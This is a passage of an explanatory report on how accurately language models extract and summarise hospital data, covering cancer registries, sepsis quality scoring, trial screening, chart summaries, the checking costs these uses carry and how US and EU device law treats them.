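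The British Columbia Cancer Registry already uses a language model for the simpler task of assigning each report to one of 19 tumour groups. *ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Six small models, each trained on the registry's reports, vote on the group. Three read the beginning of the report and three read the end. If at least five agree, the software accepts the answer. If they don't, or if the answer is one of four groups known to be difficult, such as skin cancer, the report goes to Mistral Nemo, a language model that runs on the registry's own computers. The prompt usually lists only two to four possible groups.

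About 15% to 20% of reports take the second route. On 2,058 test reports, the combination had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the six small models alone and 0.88 for the language model alone. The older rule-based software scored about 0.64 and gave no answer for 40% of cases. Skin cancer remained difficult, with an F1 of 0.58.

In this system, doubtful cases go to another model instead of a person. That is easier to accept for tumour groups than for final codes, because the group mainly decides which specialist registrar gets the case, and a registrar who receives a skin cancer filed under breast will probably notice. Gondara and colleagues report that manual review fell by 60% to 70%. The saving is more likely to be 500 to 600 hours a year than the 900 they claim, because they estimate that the whole task took 800 to 900 hours.

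### The reports that nobody opens

Before a registry codes a report, staff or software must decide whether it describes a cancer the registry has to record. If the SEER software flags a report as not reportable, the registry uses it only to update its information on existing patients, and the report then leaves the workflow. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a missed cancer may go unrecorded unless another document mentions it.

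The Kentucky Cancer Registry had been using a filter trained on reports from Seattle. The filter was 98.6% accurate on Seattle's reports but sent Kentucky's staff far too many irrelevant reports. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, therefore trained a new filter on 1.38 million Kentucky reports. They tried three versions, two of them weighted towards catching cancers, and tested them on about 418,000 other reports.

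| Weighting | F1 score | Cancer reports missed | Other reports sent to staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.971 | 2.4% (about 3,700) | 2.1% (about 5,500) |
| 15 to 1 | 0.922 | 0.3% (478) | 9.7% (25,448) |
| 30 to 1 | 0.901 | 0.2% (about 300) | 12.8% (about 33,700) |

The registry had capped false alarms at 10% and chose the middle version, even though the unweighted one had the best F1 score. Moving from the first version to the second adds about six false alarms for each extra cancer report caught, and moving from the second to the third adds roughly 50. The old Seattle filter missed more cancer reports (1.0%) and raised more false alarms (18.3%) than the chosen version. A threshold that works at one registry therefore needs to be tested again at the next.

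The 0.3% could be too high or too low. Hands and colleagues read 30 of the 478 reports counted as missed and found nothing reportable in 26 of them. Staff, who work quickly and prefer to keep too much, had labelled those 26 wrongly. The other four were real misses, all of them rare cases. If that sample is typical, roughly 60 of the 478 were real misses.

The Seattle filter had already discarded half of the test reports, and no person had read them. The team counted all of these as correctly discarded. A later blinded audit of 600 reports included 243 of them, and specialists found no reportable cancer in those 243. That is reassuring, but zero in 243 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, which across some 209,000 reports would be about 2,500 missed cancer reports. Ruling that out would mean reading thousands of reports that almost certainly contain no reportable cancer.

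The audit also found staff had wrongly labelled 62 of 300 reports as reportable. The new filter repeated 61 of these errors, so it had learned the staff's caution as well as their knowledge.

Hands and colleagues give three reasons why language models are not yet used for this work. Privacy rules keep the reports inside the registry, the registry has few of the chips needed to run large models there, and it has no way to check such models for invented findings and bias on this scale. British Columbia worked around the first two problems by using a fairly small model.

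### Reporting the quality of sepsis care

US hospitals must also report on how well they treat certain conditions. One measure, SEP-1, records whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, got a set of tests and treatments in time. Scoring a single patient takes 63 steps, and people who score the same chart often disagree.

In 2024, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues at the University of California San Diego had a language model do the scoring (*Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*). The model agreed with the manual result 90% of the time (UC San Diego Health, 2024). The test covered only 100 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

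The hospital system has since replaced the outside contractor who reviewed its charts with a workflow in which the model scores the cases and people check them. Medicare asks the hospital system for only 20 cases a month, about four months after the patients go home. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomized trial that tested whether doctors would do better if they heard about every case right away.

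A trial randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors to two groups. When a patient with sepsis left the hospital, Llama 3.1 8B scored the care three times and the majority answer counted. Doctors in the first group were emailed the result. If the care had failed, the email also gave the reason and advice on improving the care or its documentation. Doctors in the second group got feedback only if their patient was among the 20 chosen that month. Over seven months and 301 patients, care met the standard in 82.9% of cases in the first group and 70.1% in the second (adjusted difference 13.0 points, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4).

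Most of the gain came from one item, a large dose of intravenous fluid. Doctors missed it for 3 of 180 patients in the feedback group and 16 of 121 in the other. A doctor can meet this item by giving the fluid or by writing down a good reason for giving less, such as heart failure. The share of patients who received the full dose rose by less, and that rise could be due to chance. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The trial therefore gives little evidence that patients fared better, although the hospital's score improved.

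Three experienced reviewers checked every case and agreed with the model on 92% of them. This figure may be somewhat high because the reviewers were checking the model's answers instead of scoring the charts themselves, and because the team improved the system during the trial.

Even so, 92% may be good enough for estimating an average. Suppose the true rate of good care is 70% and the model is wrong on 8% of both good and bad cases. It would report 66.8%, about three points too low. A perfect reviewer who scored only 20 cases would typically get only within 20 points of the true rate, because small samples vary a lot by chance. For tracking a hospital's performance, scoring every case with some errors is better than scoring 20 without any. The model's scores would be a poor basis for judging one doctor, since the typical doctor in the trial had five or six patients and one wrong score would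 move the result by nearly 20 points.

Errors in the official submission can cost a hospital money. CMS, the Medicare agency, validates the data that hospitals send in and gives each hospital a score for agreement. For payments in fiscal year 2027, that score depends entirely on data abstracted from charts, which is the kind the San Diego model produces. Measures taken straight from electronic fields have a weight of zero, according to a CMS webinar (2024). CMS's *Fiscal Year 2028 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Guide* (2026) lists validation among the programme's requirements, and a hospital that doesn't meet them all loses a quarter of its annual payment increase (CMS, 2026). The San Diego team measured agreement with the hospital's own reviewers, which is only a guide to agreement with Medicare's. If the hospital's reviewers and the model misread a rule in the same way, the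 model would score well against those reviewers and the hospital could still do badly in Medicare's validation.

### Counting patients in a table

Much hospital administration starts from data that are already in fixed fields. For example, a manager might ask how many patients arrived by ambulance last night and were not admitted. Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, found that models handled such questions badly when they had to answer directly, even though there was no free text to misread.

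The team extracted small tables of 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns from the records of 50,000 emergency department visits at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They tested nine models on counting the rows that met one condition, or filtering by several conditions at once, including at least one exclusion. The table shows results for the three larger models that the team tested with both kinds of prompt.

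| | Count, direct answer | Count, step by step | Filter, direct answer | Filter, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 77.6% | 49.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.0% | 72.3% | 35.2% | 73.1% |

Longer tables were the main cause of errors. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o was right about 95% of the time on the smallest tables and less than 60% on the largest, which had only 25 rows. An emergency department can see 25 patients in a few hours.

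In the third method, the model wrote a short Python program to do the counting, and the computer ran it on the table. GPT-4o and the two Qwen models were then almost always right on the filter task. The test used only 50 tables per model, and some models failed it for a trivial reason. Llama 3.3 70B returned its program in the wrong format 98% of the time. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models would probably score higher when answering directly, but there is still no reason to have a language model count when a program can do it exactly. Models also did far better on billing codes once they could look them up.

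Abstention would help little with direct answers, because the models gave no sign of doubt when their counts were wrong. A program is easier to check, because an analyst can read the one line that defines "not admitted" and see whether it wrongly includes patients who were transferred to another hospital. But if the definition is wrong, the program gives the same plausible, wrong number every day until somebody reads that line.

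### Screening patients for clinical trials

Trial screening is formally a research use, but it affects individual patients. Staff search health records for patients who might meet a trial's criteria, read the likely charts in full, and invite those who qualify. The information needed to check many criteria is only in the notes, so a language model can do the first search.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 300 qualify for a trial, and a model with 90% recall and 95% specificity screens them all.

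| | Qualify | Don't qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model flags the patient | 270 | 485 |
| Model doesn't flag the patient | 30 | 9,215 |

Staff read the 755 flagged charts and reject the 485 patients who don't qualify. If they read carefully, precision rises from 36% to nearly 100%, and the model's false positives only take up staff time. Recall stays at 90% because nobody reads the other 9,245 charts, and the 30 eligible patients among them never hear about the trial.

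It is also hard to tell how many eligible patients the model misses. Only about one in 300 of the unflagged patients qualifies, so staff who read 300 of these patients' charts, chosen at random, would find one on average and often none. To find ten, they would have to read around 3,000. Kentucky has the same problem with its discarded reports.

Kentucky's remedy would work here too, but it would take more staff time. If the hospital lowered the threshold so that recall rose to 97% and specificity fell to 85%, the model would find 21 more eligible patients, and staff would have to read 1,746 charts instead of 755. At half an hour a chart, that is about 500 extra hours, or 24 for each additional patient. That might well be worthwhile for a trial of a treatment for a rare and fatal disease, but not for a trial that already has more candidates than places. Software that returns a separate answer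 for each criterion can find more eligible patients with less staff time, by sending a patient's chart to staff when the model's confidence is low for one criterion and high for the others.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built a screening tool called RECTIFIER and tested it on patients for a heart failure trial. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a 2026 review, reports that across 13 criteria the tool was right for 97.9% to 100% of patients and trained study staff for 91.7% to 100%. The largest gap was on whether the patient had symptoms of heart failure, which is a matter of judgment. The tool was right for 97.9% of patients and staff for 91.7%. Staff who check the patients the tool flags will therefore make some mistakes, and they would also miss eligible patients if they did the first search themselves.

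Errors add up across the 13 criteria, as they did across the ten questions about each lung patient at Stanford. One wrong answer is enough to exclude an eligible patient. An ineligible patient may fail several criteria, and the model would flag that patient by mistake only if it got all of those wrong.

A randomized trial can compare two ways of screening without anyone reading the rejected charts. If patients are randomly assigned to manual or software-assisted screening, both groups contain about the same share of eligible people, so the method that finds more of them has missed fewer. Mass General Brigham took this approach in its 2025 randomized trial of AI-assisted prescreening. This design can't identify which patients each method missed. If they are mostly older people, or people whose notes are at another clinic, as Flatiron suspected of some of its breast cancer patients, the drug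 trial will enroll a group that differs from the patients who later take the drug.

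## Answers used in the care of one patient

A patient whom a trial-screening tool misses may lose the chance to try a new drug, but still gets ordinary treatment. The risk is more direct when a doctor uses a model's answer to choose that treatment. For example, if a doctor asks whether a patient has any allergies and the model misses an old letter about a reaction to penicillin, the doctor could prescribe penicillin. Doctors are likely to ask such questions. Medical Economics (2025) gave "Does this patient have any allergies?" as an example of what staff can ask ChatEHR, a tool built into the record system at Stanford's hospitals.

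Some errors cancel out in a hospital's average, as in the San Diego sepsis scores, but a wrong cancer stage for one patient isn't offset by the opposite mistake for someone else. Doctors also have less time to catch an error. A researcher can find one months later and rerun the analysis, and an insurer can refund a payment, but a doctor may write the prescription minutes after reading the answer.

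Most of the serious harm comes from errors in a few fields. A missed allergy can cause a fatal reaction. If nobody notices that a patient takes an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), the patient may bleed heavily during surgery. The wrong cancer stage can lead to an operation for someone who needed drugs. If a tool fills in 40 fields and makes no errors in 39 but gets the allergy field wrong for one patient in ten, its overall accuracy is still 99.75%.

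### How often an answer is dangerously wrong

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (March 2026), the test that compared short and long records, also measured how serious the errors were. It used the records of 183 people who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. An oncologist answered up to 21 fixed questions about each person, such as which breast the tumour was in, whether it had hormone receptors, and whether the patient had treatment before surgery. For each of the 1,664 questions, the models got the patient's whole record and a list of the allowed answers.

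The best model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. An automatic grader marked 95.3% of its answers correct and flagged the other 78. The oncologist then judged those 78 against the records, without seeing the reference answers.

| Oncologist's verdict on the flagged answers | Answers | Share of all 1,664 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong, but unlikely to affect care | 15 | 0.9% |
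| Wrong, and could affect diagnosis or treatment | 48 | 2.9% |

If a doctor asks 25 questions a day and the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer with a clinically significant error on a given day is 1 − 0.971^25, or 52%. Some records and questions are harder than others, so the errors would actually cluster on fewer days, but the average would still be about 0.7 a day, or 14 in a month of 20 working days.

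The 3% error rate may be too low. The oncologist read only the answers that the grader had flagged, so any errors among the other 1,586 went uncounted. The team also left out many of the hard questions. The oncologist had answered all 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and the team dropped the 242 whose answers changed. Many of those records were probably unclear, but a doctor in a clinic would still have to ask about them. If the model had made clinically significant errors on 10% of the dropped questions, its overall rate would have been 3.8%. The list of allowed answers probably lowered the error rate too. However, the model is more than two years old, and a current one would probably make fewer errors.

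Accuracy also varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. The best models scored between 87% and 100% on single questions. Questions about the order of treatments and about numerical values were the hardest. Across the 14 models, accuracy on whether a patient had been treated before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%. Accuracy also depends on how a hospital installs the model. When the team compressed Llama 3.1 70B to run on cheaper hardware, its accuracy fell to 92.1% with one method and 65.1% with another, so a hospital has to test the version it will run.

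The team also asked the models every question in a second wording with the same meaning. In 38 cases, the grader marked one of Llama 3.1 70B's two answers right and the other wrong. In 16 of these, the oncologist judged the wrong answer clinically significant, so the wording determined whether a doctor got the right answer or a potentially harmful one.

Asking the model each question in two wordings and comparing the answers would miss about half of the serious errors. The two wordings led to different answers about 45 times. In 38 of those cases one answer was right, and only 16 of the 38 involved a serious error. Even if the other seven disagreements all involved serious errors, the comparison would have caught at most 23 of the 48 serious errors. In the rest, the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

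### Summaries that hospitals already use

The Finnish questions each had one short answer, but hospital doctors often ask for summaries, which contain many statements. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the first months of ChatEHR, which lets staff ask questions about a patient's whole chart. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors and other clinicians in September 2025, after a training video that told them to verify the answers. In three months, 1,075 people used it in 23,000 sessions, and about 30% of their requests were for summaries. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users, according to Stanford's Shah Lab.

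Shah and colleagues used software to split 719 summaries into single statements and compare each with the chart. The average summary had 0.73 statements with no support in the chart and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one statement that was unsupported or contradicted the chart, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. In an earlier sample from the pilot, reviewers found that the model's errors were mostly getting the order of events wrong, confusing numbers such as laboratory values, attributing actions to the wrong person, and misreading the purpose of a set of tests.

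Stanford's software probably counted too many errors. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, used a similar automatic check on a chart tool at Duke University, then reviewed the results for five patients by hand. The check had flagged 17 of 187 statements. Eleven of the 17 were in the chart, and two more were true but had no citation. The other four were real errors, such as outdated information and symptoms in the wrong list. All 170 statements it had passed were correct. If Stanford's software raised false alarms at the same rate, the real figure there would be closer to 0.5 errors per summary than 2.33, though 17 flagged statements are a small sample for this adjustment.

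Neither hospital has shown how many patients the errors harmed. A smaller Stanford project came closer by asking doctors how much harm each draft could have done. From August to October 2025, a tool called MedAgentBrief emailed draft discharge summaries every morning to the 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* reports that it wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and that doctors used its text for 57% of the discharges. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that they gave feedback on 100 drafts. Omissions were the most common error (25%), followed by inaccuracies (20%) and invented facts (2%).

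The doctors rated 21 of the 100 drafts as having the potential for mild harm, one for moderate harm and none for severe harm. Stanford's article puts another 88 in the no-harm group, but that would make 110 drafts, so the right number is probably 78. In the moderate case, the draft recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The patient's next doctor could have thought the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

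These ratings are for unedited drafts, so they are weak evidence about the errors that remained after the doctors had signed. A hundred drafts are also too few to show that severe harm is rare. Still, the results fit those of other studies, in which errors are common but seldom judged dangerous. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 42% of GPT-4's clinical summaries contained invented facts and 47% had clinically relevant omissions, although the average potential for harm was low. Omissions are harder for a doctor to notice than invented facts, because nothing on the page looks wrong. If a summary leaves out a test whose result is still pending, for example, the question that prompted the test will seem settled.

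The alternative to these tools is the conventional discharge report, which is often late or incomplete, with measurable effects on patients' safety, according to more than 15 years of research reviewed in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), summaries from a model built into the record system needed less editing than doctors' own summaries to approach the same standard, though they contained more invented facts. Models also find information that doctors miss. At Stanford, pathologists had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node without identifying the cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital in the patient's chart, which led them to the answer.

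### When to use an answer without checking it

Whether an answer is good enough to use unchecked depends on what an error would cost:

expected harm = error rate × average harm of one error.

Using the answer unchecked makes sense only if the expected harm is lower than both the cost of checking it and the cost of going without it. To compare the three, a hospital has to put them in the same unit. Money is a crude unit for harm to patients, but hospitals already weigh such harm against staff time when they decide which drugs a second nurse must check. Shah and colleagues value a doctor's time at $120 an hour, or $2 a minute.

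Suppose a model compiles a medication list when a patient arrives at the hospital, and 3% of the entries are wrong, roughly the Finnish rate. Checking one entry against its source takes a minute. The harm figures below are invented. The anticoagulant figure assumes that one error in 20 leads to a serious bleed or clot, which the hospital values at $100,000.

| Entry | Average harm of an error | Expected harm at a 3% error rate | Cost of checking | Error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile |
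| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vitamin D | $10 | $0.30 | $2 | 20% |
| Blood pressure tablet | $200 | $6 | $2 | 1% |
| Anticoagulant | $5,000 | $150 | $2 | 0.04% |

The same error rate is acceptable for the vitamin and far too high for the anticoagulant. With a much better model, the blood pressure tablet entry would no longer be worth checking, but the anticoagulant entry still would be. Even at an error rate of 0.3%, the expected harm from the anticoagulant entry would be $15, more than seven times the cost of checking it.

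Checking entries one by one doesn't catch a drug missing from the list. To find one, someone has to ask the patient, call the pharmacy or read the chart. If this takes ten minutes, it costs $20, still much less than $150. The hospital would therefore do better to ask every patient about anticoagulants than to check every vitamin.

The time needed to check a tool's answers depends on how it presents them. Duke's tool linked every statement to the passage it was based on. In a trial with 20 clinicians and staff, tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with the tool and 9.7 without it, even though participants had to verify their work. Reviewers who didn't know which method a participant had used found the results produced with the tool at least as accurate, within the trial's margin. At Stanford, doctors thought that drafts of discharge summaries saved them more than ten minutes each, but the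 system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. Revising a long draft apparently takes almost as long as writing one, even if it feels easier. A hospital that relied on its doctors' estimates would therefore underestimate how long checking takes.

Software can reduce the cost of checking by flagging the sentences that most need it. In *CARE* (2026), one such method flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had marked as hallucinated, so about 12% of the errors would get through if doctors checked only what it flagged. For the anticoagulant entry, that would leave an expected harm of about $18, so the doctor should still check that entry every time.

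Sometimes nobody has time to check the model's answer. If an unconscious patient arrives with a head injury, the doctor can't ask whether they take anticoagulants, and the pharmacy may be closed. The model's answer, which is right 97% of the time, is then the only one available. The doctor might sensibly act on a "yes" by ordering the drug that reverses the anticoagulant, but treat a "no" as unreliable until a blood test confirms it.

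A clinic that wants to contact patients who are overdue for a colonoscopy can accept far more errors. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 patients are overdue, and the model has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its list will contain 450 patients who are overdue and 475 who aren't, so 51% of the entries are wrong. If an unnecessary letter costs $5, including the phone call to sort it out, errors will cost an average of about $2.60 per entry. Checking each chart for two minutes would cost $4, so the clinic should send the letters without checking. Without the list, 450 people who need a colonoscopy wouldn't hear from the clinic.

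This is a clinical use because it affects which patients get a medical test, but it tolerates an error rate that would be unacceptable in most research. Similarly, one of Stanford's automated tools flags patients who may have an infection after surgery. The hospital expects only about one in ten flagged patients to be infected, and trained reviewers check the flagged cases.

The model misses 50 overdue patients, which does no harm if the clinic had no other way of finding them. But if the clinic stops its old reminders because it now has the list, some of those 50 will miss a letter they would otherwise have received, and a missed cancer is a far greater harm than the loss of $5.

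### Where the law draws the line

US law decides whether software counts as a medical device mainly by its intended use, and it sets no fixed limit on errors. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of health software from the definition of a medical device. One kind provides administrative support for a hospital or clinic, such as billing, claims and appointments. The Act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions. Hospitals can use software outside the definition without FDA review.

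FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document from January, explains the second exclusion. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't reach billing or scheduling software unless it has a clinical decision component. Decision support falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
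2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The same extracted fact can be good enough for billing or research but not for clinical decisions. For example, a model might extract from a specialist's report that a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.

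| What the software does with the diagnosis | Status under US law |
| --- | --- |
| Proposes a code for the bill | Administrative, not a device |
| Includes it in a summary for the doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Lists treatment options for the doctor, with the guideline they come from | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Combines it with other facts to warn the doctor of a possible stroke in progress | Device |
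| Recommends a treatment directly to the patient | Device |

The warning is a device because the FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, as the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA also says that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, gets worse under time pressure. This is consistent with the head injury example, which supports using an unchecked answer in an emergency. If nobody can check the answer at the bedside, someone needs to have measured the tool's errors beforehand, and the device rules are a way to require that.

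The January guidance also relaxed one rule. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA won't enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This includes, for example, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. The requirements still apply to software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

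The fourth criterion is a weaker safeguard for extracted data than it seems. The FDA recommends that software tell the doctor about missing, corrupted or unexpected input, but a wrong dose in the right format is none of these. If the model overlooked the penicillin letter, the allergy field would read "none known", as it does for most healthy patients. A link to the source passage would let the doctor catch a misread dose, but the software can't link to the source of a fact that the model didn't find.

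The EU makes a similar distinction. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. Purely administrative software isn't a medical device. The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment, including rules on data quality and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's high-risk obligations, the National Law Review reported. The European Parliament says they now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which include medical devices. The Commission can limit AI Act requirements that overlap with the device rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

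### Billing data on the doctor's screen

Both systems assume that a tool's maker can say what its output is for. But a doctor can read a diagnosis in the chart years after it was extracted for an administrative purpose.

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. His doctor's practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests codes and a summary for incoming documents. The man had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the entry in his record described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed doses of several drugs. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to an NHS representative, a member of staff noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but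 was distracted and saved the original version.

The invitation did little harm, as one would expect from the colonoscopy example. The man worried for an evening, and a nurse cleared it up with him the next day. The entry in the record was more dangerous, because a doctor treating him in an emergency could have believed he had diabetes and took those drugs. Anima had registered Annie in the UK's lowest-risk device class, which requires a clinician to review the output before anyone acts on it or files it. Tools whose output informs care decisions may belong in a higher class with stricter controls, and Anima was applying for that class in July 2025.

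Wrong codes affected care long before language models. England's guidance for screening services, *Diabetic eye screening*, describes a practice that recorded a person's diabetes with the wrong code, so the monthly data sent to the screening service left the person out. Digital Health's *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* reported that practices had recorded some patients as vaccinated when they had only been invited, so these patients wouldn't have received another invitation. The government said it had no evidence of harm. Unlike the man in London, the people affected in both cases had no letter to alert them to the mistake.

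A better chart tool doesn't solve this problem. The automatic checks at Stanford and Duke compare a summary with the chart, so a summary that repeats a false diagnosis from the chart counts as correct. More than half of ChatEHR's sessions also draw on records from other health organisations, whose coding Stanford can't control. In the Blue Cross audit described earlier, fewer than 20% of the women coded as having anaemia from blood loss met the clinical criteria. If a model accurately reported that code from one of their charts, there would still be a more than 80% chance that the woman never had the condition.

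AI scribes can also put errors into the chart. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had collected cases in which scribes got drug names and diagnoses wrong, including one where a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name.

The expected-harm rule has to include these later uses, but a billing office has little reason to count them. Suppose 5% of the codes that a model proposes are wrong, each wrong code costs the office $50 in refunds and corrections, and checking a code costs $4. Without checking, the expected cost is $2.50 per code, so the office decides not to check. Now suppose the codes also go into the chart, and one wrong code in 100 leads to a treatment error that costs $20,000. That adds $200 to the average harm of a wrong code and raises the expected harm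 to $12.50 per code. This is about three times the cost of checking, so checking is worthwhile for the hospital even though it isn't for the billing office's own budget.

Regulators are unlikely to catch this, at least in the US. The coding tool is exempt as administrative software. The tool that shows the code to a doctor can be exempt too, because the doctor can look up the source, which here is the false code. The FDA recommends that decision support software identify its inputs and their quality requirements, but nobody checks before sale whether an exempt tool does so.

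Hospitals can themselves do much to make billing data safer to use in patient care. They can record who or what entered each diagnosis and for what purpose, and keep unconfirmed billing codes off the list of current conditions that doctors see. A clinician can then confirm the few codes that could change a prescription, such as kidney failure or a bleeding disorder, before they go on that list. Staff can leave less urgent errors, such as the wrong knee on an old claim, until someone needs the correct information.

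## What expert checking catches and what it misses

Asking a clinician to confirm a code before it reaches the list of current conditions helps only if the clinician notices when the code is wrong. Many of the studies described so far recommend human oversight, which can mean three different jobs. Experts build the reference standard. They also check a sample of the model's output, before a hospital starts using it and again later. In some uses, a person reviews every record before anyone relies on it. People miss different errors in each job, and a hospital may do one well and still do another badly.

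### How experts settle the right answers

Careful teams use double annotation, in which two people read the same record separately and fill in the same form. In adjudication, the two readers then settle their differences by discussion, or a more senior person decides. The method works because one reader's mistake usually shows up as a disagreement. If each reader misses 10% of the strokes and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 1%. But the misses often aren't independent. If the only mention of a stroke is in a scanned letter that neither reader opens, the reference standard will record that the patient never had one, and a model that finds the stroke in the letter will be marked wrong.

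Reading every chart twice takes a lot of time, so teams repeat only some of them. Klusty and colleagues had an independent reviewer repeat only 10 of the 100 charts, and the work still took about 55 hours. The other 90 charts were read only once, and the model found a few events that the annotators had missed. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (2026) also reports that a model found an outcome the human reviewers had overlooked.

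Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, used this kind of disagreement systematically. Hospital staff without formal clinical training had recorded eight items, such as the site of the blocked artery, from 2,416 reports on operations to remove a clot from the brain. The best of 22 open models, Llama 3.3 70B, matched the staff on 94.8% of answers. For each item, a panel of two stroke specialists and four medical students judged 20 randomly chosen cases in which the model and the staff disagreed. The votes were weighted so that the two specialists together could outvote all the students. The model did better than the staff on seven of the eight items.

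Experts who check only the reports where the model and staff disagree can tell which is more accurate, but not how often either is wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 reports has one yes/no answer. The model gets 50 wrong and the staff get 60 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. The model and staff then disagree on 70 reports, and the experts find the staff wrong on 40 and the model wrong on 30. The experts correctly conclude that the model is better, because the shared mistakes add equally to both totals. But they would put the model's error rate at 3% instead of 5%, because they never read the 20 reports that both got wrong.

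Two details weaken this ranking. Each item had only 20 cases, so on a yes/no item the model would have to win at least 15 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The staff had also worked from tables containing details that weren't in the reports, while the panel judged from the reports alone, so staff could lose a case even when their answer was true of the patient.

The model's answers can also influence the reference standard. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction* (Poser et al., 2026), neurologists settled the right answers for 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis after seeing the answers of both the trained staff and the models. This exposed staff mistakes, especially about scans and the timing of treatments, but it may also have biased the neurologists towards the models' answers. The team then revised the prompt over nine rounds, scoring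 it against the same 30 reports each time. The final error rate was 1.48%, compared with about 2% for the neurologists. With 18 items per report, that is about 8 wrong answers against 11. This difference could easily be chance, and a prompt tuned on these reports would probably do worse on new ones.

If people and models make different mistakes, a team can divide the work between them. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with three models on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Each report had 185 fields, and experts had double-checked the reference answers. The research assistant got 98.4% of fields right, or about 3 wrong per report. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0% right, or about 26 wrong per report.

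The model rarely misread the medicine. In a typical error, it read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but didn't split them across the three required fields, which a simple format check would catch. It did well on dates (97%) and measurements (93%) but got only 77% of the categories right, because these required it to interpret denials and match the doctor's wording to a fixed list. (The scores by type of field average about 78%, not 86%, so the paper must have calculated them on a different basis.) Li and colleagues suggest letting software check the mechanical fields and having people check those that need interpretation. This saves less time than it seems to, because 176 of the 185 fields are categories or free text.

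### How many records to check

A reference standard of 50 or 100 records gives a fair idea of a model's accuracy on common items. Rare errors need a much larger sample. If an error affects a share *p* of records, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of records contain errors, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if experts find no errors in 300 records, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. When they find no errors, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of records checked, so it takes about 3,000 records with no errors to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Finding even a few errors raises the limit considerably.

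| Errors found | Highest plausible rate, 300 records | Highest plausible rate, 3,000 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

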